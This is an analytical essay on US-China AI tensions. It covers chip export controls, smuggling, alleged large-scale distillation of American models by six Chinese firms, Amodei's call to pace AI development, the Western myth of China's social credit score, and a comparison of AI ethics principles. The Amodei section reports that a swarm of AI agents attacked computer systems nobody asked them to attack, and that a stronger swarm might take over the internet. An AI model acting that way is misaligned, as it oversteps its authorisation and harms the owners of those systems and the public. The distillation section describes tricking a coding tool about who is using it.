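Chinese AI companies are short of advanced chips largely because the United States has restricted sales to them since October 2022. Both governments have solid grounds for mistrust. Senior American officials have said openly that they want to keep China well behind in advanced computing. The United States, in turn, has seen smugglers take banned chips to China, and three of its agencies accuse Chinese companies of building their models by copying American ones.

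### What the United States restricted

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most powerful AI chips, the machines that make advanced chips, and parts for supercomputers. It would normally refuse these licences. Americans also needed permission to help Chinese factories make advanced chips. The rules covered many chips made abroad with American technology. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical history of the controls, describes Japan and the Netherlands, which both make chipmaking machines, as unwilling participants.

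A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on a scale of processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The connection speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that pass results to one another. Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds, so Nvidia made a version with a slower connection, 400 gigabytes a second, and called it the A800. It sold the A800 in China until the Commerce Department dropped the connection test a year later, which meant the A800 needed a licence too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was much slower at calculation but had fast memory, which made it useful for inference, or running a model after training.

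| Date | What Washington did | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Introduced the first broad controls | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Dropped the connection test, which ended A800 sales | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Added many Chinese companies and more chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Withdrew a Biden rule on where in the world AI chips could go | Looser |
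| July 2025 | Allowed the H20 again | Looser |
| December 2025 | Agreed to sales of the stronger H200, with a 25 per cent cut for the US government | Looser |
| November 2026 | Issued a rule on remote use of American chips | Tighter |

Congress has been less willing than President Trump to loosen chip export controls. Senate Democrats pressed him on the controls while he was meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Talking Points Memo reported that by November many Republicans were also signalling support for a bill to tighten the controls.

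### How much of the containment charge is true

The Commerce Department justified the 2022 rules on military and human rights grounds, saying that China used advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and run surveillance. The critic in the Cairo Review replies that the companies building China's best models are civilian and have little or no connection to the military. That may be true of the companies, but the same chip can train a chatbot or simulate a weapon, and an exporter can't easily tell who will be using it in two years.

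Three weeks before the rules came out, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave a broader reason in a speech in Washington. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

Beijing took this to be the real purpose of the rules. Its foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve American technological hegemony. In March 2023 Xi Jinping said that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China.

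Chinese officials are right that Washington wants to hold China back in advanced computing, and current and former American officials have said as much in public. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on the controls in Biden's White House and later joined Anthropic, criticised them as too weak, telling a Senate committee that Biden's team had moved too slowly to "maintain and extend America's lead" (Chhabra 2025). Trump prefers to sell China more chips, but he told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins".

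The wider charge, that Washington wants to stop China's development, has much less support. Sullivan denied in 2023 that the controls were a "technology blockade" and said they covered a narrow slice of technology. Trade in most other goods continued, and Washington approved the H200 for export to China, which a government trying to cripple Chinese AI would be unlikely to do.

Even loosening the export controls has produced mistrust. When the H20 chip went back on sale in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Beijing later relented on the more powerful H200, letting ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy it by early 2026, according to Transformer's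 *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*. Lutnick probably described the policy accurately, so the officials who took offence had not misunderstood him.

### Smuggled and rented chips

American officials also have good evidence that Chinese buyers evade the rules. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. In under a year, the company and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to China and other banned destinations.

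Much larger figures have been published, but on weaker evidence. A Fortune commentary, reprinted as ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips held by Chinese companies and the Chinese military at $10 billion. It focuses on Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer whose chief executive is an alleged Chinese spy. No court has ruled on either allegation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in December 2026 that he did not believe she was a spy and that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. PBS News reported that he also testified that he now believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, something the company had long played down.

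A Chinese company can also rent chips in a data centre in another country. No chip enters China, so a rule on exports of goods doesn't obviously apply. The November 2026 rule deals with this kind of access. Renting this way may be legal, so it is poor evidence of bad faith. But to an official who wants to limit China's computing power, it looks much the same as smuggling.

### The accusation against six companies

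Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. The weaker model acquires some of the stronger one's skill at a fraction of the cost. The most valuable answers include the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning, which American companies usually hide from users.

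Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. American officials object to companies distilling a rival's model secretly and against the rival's terms of use. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused groups, most of them Chinese, of doing this on an "industrial scale" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). He promised to share information with American companies and help them coordinate, a response that Lawfare found underwhelming.

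On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint security advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of how the companies develop AI. They also describe a grey market of "transfer stations", resellers who disguise where a request comes from, and say the operators' software switched to another route when a provider blocked one.

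Some of the accusations are specific. Moonshot allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, one of the best Chinese models. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into believing that it was a MiniMax product.

The agencies published less evidence than this detail suggests. For each company, they list models and skills but not the account records or sample exchanges an outsider would need to check the attribution. The dates in the DeepSeek entry are also inconsistent. The agencies write that the company distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had also released the first versions of R1 and V3 by January 2025. The agencies may mean the later versions, but that would not explain why the list includes models released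 after the period they give.

Their claim that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading is better supported, since DeepSeek stated in its own technical report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek has denied deliberate copying. In material published with a 2025 article in Nature, its researchers said that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that they had not added such answers on purpose.

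The Chinese government called the September accusation "groundless", and an embassy spokesman described it as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The agencies wrote that the copying went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", which The Next Web's reporter noted is a weaker charge than saying that Beijing directed it.

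At least some of the six probably copied American models on a large scale. American companies can see the traffic on their own systems, and Chinese developers with too few chips have an obvious motive. The claim that copying is the core of Chinese AI is much more doubtful. DeepSeek, for example, has published training methods that developers elsewhere have adopted and that nobody can get by questioning a chatbot.

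American restrictions also make copying more tempting. The fewer chips a company has, the more it gains by copying, and because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict access from China, a Chinese company can't buy an ordinary subscription without breaking their rules. Evading these restrictions gives Washington a reason to add more. The agencies advise American companies that suspect distillation to alter their models' answers subtly without telling the customer, which could deepen the mistrust.

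### Amodei's offer and Beijing's reply

Four days after the accusation, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. It gives two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

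He proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and pay close attention to verification, meaning ways to check compliance without relying on a government's word.

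Amodei accepts that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". In the same essay, he asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking machines, and to crack down on smuggling, remote access and distillation. He also expects a coordinated slowdown to preserve the American lead. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

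Two days later, China's foreign ministry warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026). Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to shut China out of AI governance. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that Chinese officials also saw it as "further proof" that the United States was pursuing hegemony in AI, although Amodei does not speak for the government and Trump dismissed calls to slow down.

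The Chinese criticism had some substance. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Amodei had also written in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that he hoped a coalition of democracies would isolate its worst adversaries until they chose to "give up competing with democracies" in return for the benefits of AI. A Chinese official who had read the essay could reasonably see the new offer as a later stage of the same plan.

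Suspicion of Anthropic goes beyond officials. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to outdo him at his own speciality within a year. Liu says he keeps working because other companies would build the same systems without him, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His fear of a rival gaining a permanent lead is much like Amodei's.

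### Whether Beijing could believe the offer

An offer is informative if a sincere government would be much more likely to make it than an insincere one. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Washington would honour a joint slowdown and a 50 per cent chance that it only wants to stay ahead. A sincere Washington might offer a slowdown but keep the chip controls for fear of being cheated, say with a probability of 0.7. A Washington that only wanted to stay ahead might do the same with a probability of 0.6, because it would give up little by making the offer. Seeing the offer would then raise Beijing's estimate of sincerity from 0.50 to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.30), or about 0.54. In the assurance game with the payoffs used earlier, Beijing restrains itself only if that estimate is above 0.67.

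Beijing would learn more from a first move that required a sacrifice. If the probability that Washington would pause its own development first were 0.3 if it was sincere and only 0.05 if it was not, seeing the pause would raise Beijing's estimate that Washington was sincere to about 0.86. Lifland (2026) recommends roughly this kind of move in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. His group, the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to try to slow China down only if negotiations fail. Amodei rejects a pause in his second essay, published in November 2026, because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

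Defenders of the pairing say that the controls make a slowdown possible. If China is far behind, the United States can slow down for a while without losing its lead, even if China doesn't follow. In the assurance game, Washington then loses less if it holds back alone, so it needs less confidence that Beijing will hold back too. But the controls can have the opposite effect on Beijing. If being cut off from chips lowers China's payoff from holding back alone, say from 0 to −1, the probability that the United States will also hold back must be above 3/4, instead of 2/3, for restraint to be China's better choice.

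Anthropic has also argued that a larger lead would help the United States engage Chinese experts on safety. Its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, from May 2026, says that democracies must lead to shape the rules for AI. A stronger party can sometimes get talks on better terms, but Chinese officials object to an arrangement in which the United States writes the rules and China accepts them.

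In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) probably makes the best case for combining pressure with an offer. He accepts that China will never sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and he wants Washington to use the threat of trade restrictions to bring about a mutual deal. Such a threat can be credible only if China expects relief once it agrees. If the controls are meant to keep the largest possible lead, Washington can't trade them away without giving up that goal.

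Salib's starting point also shows when trust stops helping. Suppose a joint slowdown would keep China in second place, so that Beijing values it at 2.5 instead of 4. Racing while the United States holds back is still worth 3 to China, and racing when both countries race is still worth more than holding back alone. China then does better by racing, even if it is certain that the American offer is sincere.

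### Whether the controls closed channels for safety work

The Cairo Review's critic claims that American policy has blocked progress on an international system for AI safety. The most striking example is the blacklisting of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute. In March 2024 BAAI co-hosted a meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists proposed "red lines" that AI systems should not cross. A year later the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which requires exporters to get a licence before sending American technology to a listed organisation. The department accused a group of organisations that included BAAI of developing AI, supercomputers and chips for users close to the Chinese military. BAAI protested that the decision had no factual basis.

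It is still legal to talk to BAAI while it is on the list. The export rules do not cover published research or ordinary conversation, although sharing unpublished software for testing a model might need a licence. The larger effect of the listing is probably to make people cautious. A university lawyer in the United States has little to gain from approving a joint project with a listed institute, and a Chinese scientist who argues for working with Americans has a harder case to make at home.

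Contact continued despite these disputes. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and leading voice on AI risk, spoke at BAAI's annual conference less than three months after the listing. The Cairo Review's critic himself describes a closed meeting in Paris in February 2025, more than two years after the controls began, at which China presented its new network of AI safety organisations. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 20 September 2026, twelve days after the accusation of copying, the American treasury secretary said the two governments had established an official AI dialogue.

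The controls and listings have probably made technical cooperation rarer and more awkward, especially work that involves sharing tools or models. But "blocked" is too strong, because nobody has measured how many projects they prevented, and the American and Chinese governments had other reasons to avoid working together.

### How much better information could settle

Some of the disputed facts could be checked. The American companies could show their records to an expert both governments accept, who could judge whether the six companies copied as much as the agencies allege. Better chip tracking could replace the $10 billion figure with a count of smuggled chips. But neither step would necessarily bring the governments closer. Records that confirmed the accusation would strengthen Washington's case for restrictions, and a reliable count would mainly help the people trying to stop the smuggling.

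The Chinese belief most worth correcting is that American talk of AI safety is merely a cover for containment. Amodei's alarm about runaway AI looks genuine, since he has written about the danger for years and his proposals would slow his own company too. But he also supports the chip controls, so Beijing could accept that he is sincere and still object to them. Beijing would be more likely to change its view if Washington offered to ease a particular control in return for a Chinese commitment that Washington could verify.

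Clearing the six companies of the copying accusations would remove a real American grievance, but it probably wouldn't end the chip export controls, which began two years before the alleged copying.

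## China's social credit system as seen from Europe and the United States

Chinese officials who believe that Washington wants to keep China behind in advanced computing can quote American officials who said so. Europeans and Americans have much weaker grounds for their best-known belief about AI in China, which concerns the "social credit system". This system is a collection of records, blacklists and rewards meant to make people and companies obey the law and keep their promises. It uses little AI and does not give each citizen a single score. The common belief, however, is that the Chinese government collects data on 1.4 billion people from cameras, phones and shopping records, and that an AI system turns the data into one score per citizen, which decides who may board a plane, borrow money or send a child to a good school. This mistaken belief helped bring about a ban in European law.

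### How the picture spread

The idea of assessing everybody came from the Chinese government itself, whose State Council published a plan in 2014 for a national social credit system by 2020. According to *What do people in China think about ‘social credit’ monitoring?* (2019), an article by the political scientist Genia Kostka in Good Authority, the plan called for assessing citizens, businesses and other organisations on their creditworthiness, their respect for the law and their compliance with the government's ideology. *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden University dissertation, describes the system as a response to a perceived moral crisis in Chinese society and finds that the Party's hopes for the technology often clashed with the reality of using it nationwide.

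Western accounts often confused this plan with Sesame Credit, a private programme run by Ant Financial, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba. Sesame Credit scored customers on their online behaviour and credit history, and high scorers could get cheaper loans and faster visa applications for Luxembourg. Kostka compares it to a voluntary loyalty scheme. Translation added to the confusion. Brookings' *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real* explains that people often translate the Chinese term for credit reporting as "credit scoring", although the central bank's standard credit reports contain no score.

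The story soon reached politics and popular culture. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite the writer Rachel Botsman and Mike Pence, then the American vice president, as people who presented the system as Orwellian control. Headlines compared it to an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. Vice describes a widely shared graphic of a points system that polices every part of life, and thinks small local schemes partly inspired it. By 2019, according to *Global AI Ethics* (2019), articles alleging that China ranked its citizens using facial recognition were appearing almost every day. *Global AI Ethics* pointed out that there was no national score and that the system did not evaluate facial recognition data.

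Such corrections had little effect. In February 2023 Bertuzzi, a journalist covering the EU's negotiations over its AI law, still described social scoring as "a pervasive population control system employed in parts of China".

### What the system consists of

Jeremy Daum, who translates and studies Chinese law, describes the system in Asia Society's *The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!* as mainly a centralised set of administrative data. Government departments already kept records on the people and companies they regulate, and the system lets others look up those records. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy, gives the example of apps that tell buyers at a wholesale market whether a vendor has received a penalty.

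Most of the social credit system's activity concerns companies. In April 2025 an official said that the national platform had gathered more than 80.7 billion records from 180 million business entities, according to Xinhua's *China enhances social credit system to boost high-quality development* (2025). That is about 450 records per entity.

| Part of the system | Whom it mainly covers | What follows from it |
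|---|---|---|
| Regulators' records | Companies | Closer or lighter supervision, easier or harder access to public contracts |
| Central bank credit reports | Borrowers | Banks use them when deciding on loans |
| Court blacklist | People who evade court judgments | Limits on travel and spending |
| Local points schemes | Residents of some cities | Small rewards, and in some early schemes penalties |
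| Private scores such as Sesame Credit | Customers of the company | Discounts and services without a deposit |

Little of China's social credit system needs AI. *China’s social credit score*, a guide from MERICS, a research institute in Berlin, describes the system as "lowly digitalized" and "highly fragmented".

The local schemes came closest to the Western picture. By 2018, 43 city governments had one. Kostka described them in 2019 as mandatory, with rewards for helping neighbours and penalties for breaking traffic rules or spreading false information. SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System*, a Stanford research centre's summary of work by Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao, reports that at least ten local governments also included rules for punishing petitioners and protesters. Correcting the Western picture by mentioning only the harmless rewards would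 therefore be misleading too. But MERICS's *China’s Social Credit System in 2021* reports that by 2022 local governments had either ended the points schemes that went beyond the law or made them voluntary. In some places residents could exchange their points for toothpaste and toilet paper.

Scholars differ over what the government originally intended. MERICS writes that an all-encompassing score was never part of the plan. The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer thinks observers could be excused for seeing an early ambition to digitise and manage all of Chinese social life, which failed partly because rival departments fought over data, punishments and rewards. If he is right, the alarmed early accounts described the system poorly but were fairly accurate about what some of its designers wanted.

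### The rules of 2025 and 2026

Backer made that argument when he published an English translation of the *Opinions of the General Office of the CPC Central Committee* (2025), which the Party and the State Council issued jointly that March. The document has 23 measures and treats social credit mainly as an institution of the market economy. Local governments may evaluate individuals, but only to guide rewards, and may not include private information or anything unrelated to credit. A penalty that takes away someone's rights must have a basis in law or regulation. Officials must promptly remove people and companies from the blacklist once they have corrected a failing.

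The document also extends the system by adding blacklists for the property market, the internet, recruitment and long-term energy contracts, and by calling for closer credit supervision of livestreamers and people who run their own news accounts. The internet blacklist could be used to punish speech, depending on the conditions regulators set for it. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) judged that China still had no comprehensive score, but that its citizens had gained no better protection from state control.

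Later rules deal mostly with debt and companies. The central bank offered to remove overdue personal debts of up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) from credit records if the debts dated from 2020 to 2025 and borrowers repaid them by the end of March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *The Economic Logic Behind China's Credit Amnesty* (2025). *Corporate Reputation in China*, by the law firm CMS, describes new rules, in force since April 2026, for how companies can get negative records removed.

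In the spring of 2026 the State Council published an *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026). Beijing is thus building a comprehensive rating, but for companies. One aim is to help small firms borrow, according to Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026). A general law on social credit has been in draft since November 2022, and NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* listed it as not enacted in January 2026.

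### What Chinese citizens think of it

*China's social credit systems and public opinion* (Kostka, 2019) found that 80 per cent of respondents approved of social credit systems, 19 per cent were neutral and 1 per cent disapproved. One might expect more disapproval if the Western picture were accurate. The survey took place between February and April 2018 and covered 2,209 people, a sample representative by age, gender and region of Chinese internet users aged 14 to 65. Support was strongest among older people and among wealthier, better-educated city dwellers, whom one might expect to worry most about privacy. Kostka suggests that this last group also receives the most benefits.

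It is less clear what these people were approving of, because most had little or no experience of government scoring. In *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, a summary for MERICS, Kostka reports that more than 80 per cent of them used a commercial scheme such as Sesame Credit, while only 7 per cent thought they belonged to a local government one. Of the 43 per cent who lived in a place with a government pilot, only 11 per cent, or about 5 per cent of the whole sample, knew they were part of it. So roughly a third of those who thought they belonged to a government scheme apparently lived somewhere without one.

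Some respondents may also have hidden their real opinions. Kostka accepts that the authoritarian setting might explain part of the approval, but she points out that half of the respondents approved strongly and that her interviews gave similar results. Neither point rules out hidden opinions, because a person who is afraid to disapprove may find it safest to approve strongly, and an interview offers less anonymity than a questionnaire.

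A list experiment can get around some of this fear. People in one group read three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which. People in a second group do the same with a sensitive statement added. The difference between the groups' averages is the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement. In June 2020, 94 per cent of respondents to a Chinese online survey said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly, but the list experiment put his support at 65 to 70 per cent. If people exaggerated their approval of social credit by as much, the true figure in Kostka's survey would be a little over half. They may have exaggerated less, since criticising a credit scheme is probably safer than criticising Xi.

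Respondents may also have known little about the system's repressive uses. In 2019 Xu, Kostka and Cao ran an experiment with 750 students at three elite universities. Telling students that the system could punish people for criticising the government lowered average support from 7.5 out of 10 to about 6.6. Telling them that it punished a drunk driver did not raise support. The researchers also read about 650 state media reports on social credit, of which 2.8 per cent were negative and only one contained a sentence about possible political repression. Many Chinese people have had little chance to learn that parts of the system are repressive, although people in the West have often exaggerated how repressive it is.

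### How social scoring entered EU law

In June 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission recommended a ban on using machine learning to score citizens. Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) called the target "Chinese-style Citizen Scores". The Commission included a ban in its draft AI Act of April 2021. According to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the ban covered AI systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, used to rate people's "trustworthiness". Authorities could not use such a rating to treat people unjustifiably or disproportionately, or to disadvantage them in a context unrelated to the data.

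The Act does not mention China, but it bans what Europeans imagined China was doing, which was rating its citizens' trustworthiness. Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, said of social scoring in June 2023, "China uses it to control individuals." Genicot, a legal scholar in Brussels, quotes this statement in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* and concludes that China explicitly inspired the ban.

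The final text moved away from that model. Lawmakers extended the ban to private companies, as Europe's data protection authorities had suggested, and dropped the word "trustworthiness". Article 5(1)(c) of the 2024 Act covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It bans them if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. A landlord whose AI system turned people away over old parking fines might well break this rule. A bank that scores borrowers on relevant financial data normally would not, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes, though it would have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

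Europe had its own reasons to restrict scoring. In 1970 the French health ministry designed a system called GAMIN, which used medical certificates and details such as parents' occupations to identify children at risk. Children from poorer families were more likely to be labelled at risk, which could lead to compulsory referral to special education. Genicot describes how criticism of GAMIN helped bring about a 1978 French law against decisions based solely on automated profiling, from which a similar rule in today's EU data protection law derives. European lawmakers would probably have regulated scoring without the Chinese example, but it helps explain why they banned one form of scoring outright with relatively little debate.

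The error may have made the ban less useful in Europe. European employers and welfare offices have little reason to check their own systems if they believe that only China does social scoring. Genicot argues that they should check, because the same score can be lawful in one use and banned in another.

### Blacklisted debtors and the surveillance of Uyghurs

China's court blacklist would probably fall outside the European ban, because listing people who have ignored court judgments does not require AI. The blacklist is still one of the harshest parts of social credit. People on it cannot fly, take high-speed trains, stay in luxury hotels or send their children to expensive private schools. The state-run magazine Beijing Review also mentions limits on employment and financial services, and says the purpose is to make people repay their debts.

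Defenders of social credit can point out that every legal system needs some way to enforce judgments, and that many American states suspend the driving licences of parents who don't pay child support. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues quote researchers who found that blacklists and widespread surveillance "already exist in democracies like the United States". The comparison works fairly well for debtors but much less well for petitioners and protesters, who can't count on an independent court to overturn a political punishment.

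The evidence that China surveils Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people whose homeland is Xinjiang, in north-west China, is separate from claims about social credit. In 2019 the New York Times reported that Chinese police were using facial recognition to track Uyghurs. The same year Human Rights Watch examined a police app used in Xinjiang and found that it flagged people for investigation over lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government rejects these accusations.

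Western governments acted on this evidence. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii, among others, because of abuses in Xinjiang. In March 2021 the EU imposed sanctions on four Chinese officials and a security agency. Beijing retaliated against European politicians and researchers, and the European Parliament then froze an investment agreement with China. The social credit myth did no comparable damage, since the EU's ban on social scoring applies to systems used in Europe and had very little effect on China.

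Correcting the myth would still make some conversations easier. Europe and China now both have rules against judging people on unrelated data, and their lawyers could usefully compare how those rules work. They would also find a real disagreement, because China's 2025 rules let a serious failing in one field keep a person out of the civil service, while the European ban is meant to stop AI scores from leading to penalties in unrelated parts of life.

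The myth did not prevent an agreement on paper either. In November 2021 China joined UNESCO's other member states in recommending that nobody use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Germany and Italy had proposed the language on scoring with China in mind, but Chinese officials could accept it because they did not think it described their system. They also accepted the language on mass surveillance, even though reports of such surveillance in Xinjiang had appeared two years earlier. European governments would therefore have good reason to ask how anyone could verify a Chinese promise about surveillance, even if they understood social credit perfectly.

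## Whether American, European and Chinese values on AI conflict

China accepted UNESCO's wording on mass surveillance, perhaps because Chinese and Western ideas about AI are closer than people suppose, or perhaps because the wording is so loose that a government can accept it without changing anything. Some American officials have assumed a deep conflict. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues quote Kiron Skinner, the State Department's director of policy planning in 2019, who called the rivalry with China "a fight with a really different civilization and a different ideology". But how close the three powers are depends greatly on whether one compares their governments' declarations, their laws or their citizens' wishes.

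### Three sets of principles from the spring of 2019

Three of the best-known statements of AI principles came out within about seven weeks of one another. The European Commission's advisers, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, published their *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) on 8 April. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that includes the United States and most of the EU but not China, followed with its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the US government blacklisted in 2025, published the *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) a few days later.

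| | Beijing principles | EU guidelines | OECD principles (2024 wording) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Developers should "sufficiently" respect it | One of seven requirements, with data governance | Listed with data protection among human rights and democratic values |
| Autonomy | Listed with dignity, freedom and rights | Part of the requirement on human agency | "Autonomy of individuals" |
| Fairness | Systems "as fair as possible", with less bias | A requirement, with diversity and non-discrimination | Listed with equality and social justice |
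| Human control | Controllable systems, informed consent and ways to withdraw data | Human oversight | Human oversight, and ways to override or shut down a harmful system |

All three texts, including the Chinese one, cover all four subjects, among them privacy and autonomy. They differ more in their other content. The OECD ties its principles to democracy and the rule of law, which the Beijing text does not mention. The Beijing text also calls for avoiding a "malicious AI race" and for continuous research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence.

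The Beijing principles are weaker evidence of the Chinese state's views. According to China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019), their backers were universities, research institutes and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. TechNode (2019) pointed out that they were not a central government document. The central government's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2019, is a better guide. Its eight principles also include fairness, privacy and controllability.

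The same month, the G20's leaders, including China's, welcomed AI principles that were drawn from the OECD's and kept the reference to "democratic values". Chinese leaders call their own one-party system a democracy, so they could welcome the phrase without changing policy.

### Counting shared words

The best-known evidence that AI principles are converging is a survey of ethics guidelines from around the world by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) of ETH Zurich. They collected 84 documents from governments, companies and other bodies, tagged every passage that stated an ethical principle, and grouped the tags under eleven headings. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

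None of the documents that Jobin and her colleagues surveyed came from China. They accepted only texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and they stopped searching on 23 April 2019, a month before the Beijing principles came out. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite the survey when they write that the Beijing principles overlap substantially with others. The survey can't support that claim, though their quotations from the Chinese text do.

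Only 34 of the 84 documents mentioned freedom or autonomy, 13 mentioned dignity, and 6 mentioned solidarity. Most of the 84 came from the United States and Europe, so a Chinese text that contains little about individual autonomy isn't unusual even by Western standards. This undermines a common contrast between Chinese and Western values.

Later surveys did include China. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) found privacy, security, fairness and responsibility in Chinese principles, a list close to the one for the United States. It did not count China among the Asian countries whose principles mention safety, although the Beijing text includes a call for safe systems, so such counts depend a good deal on which documents and labels are chosen. Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, found "deep ethical convergence" in a database of more than 100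 frameworks, including those of Baidu and Tencent, but he relied on his own reading of the database's keywords. Yi Zeng created the database, worked on the Beijing principles and co-wrote the 2020 paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh, so these are not three independent findings.

### Whether the words mean the same thing

Jobin and her colleagues doubted that documents using the same words expressed the same views. Many of the documents they reviewed left privacy undefined. On transparency, data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly wanted audits, while companies preferred technical fixes. That disagreement is between regulators and businesses within the same countries.

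Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, make the fullest case that similar wording covers different aims. They compare the Chinese government's eight principles with the EU group's seven requirements. On fairness, the Europeans want to protect people from discrimination by gender, ethnicity or disability, while the Chinese committee stresses narrowing gaps between regions, improving technology in every industry and preventing data monopolies. If a hiring system brought jobs to a poor province but favoured men, a European regulator would see a clear breach, while a Chinese official could point to progress on one part of fairness. The Chinese committee does, however, also want developers to remove discrimination "as much as possible". The European text mostly sets conditions that a system must meet, while the Chinese text mostly describes goals to work towards.

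Fung and Etienne trace these differences to Confucian respect for virtuous authority in China and to the Enlightenment and the experience of totalitarianism in Europe. Their comparison of the texts is more convincing than this explanation, since they also observe that Japan, which shares much of the Confucian and Buddhist heritage, has low trust in its government. They thought Beijing was unlikely to regulate AI broadly before the technology had done serious harm. In 2022 and 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, China introduced binding rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots, each aimed at one kind of system. China's softly worded statement of principles was a poor guide to how strict its law would be.

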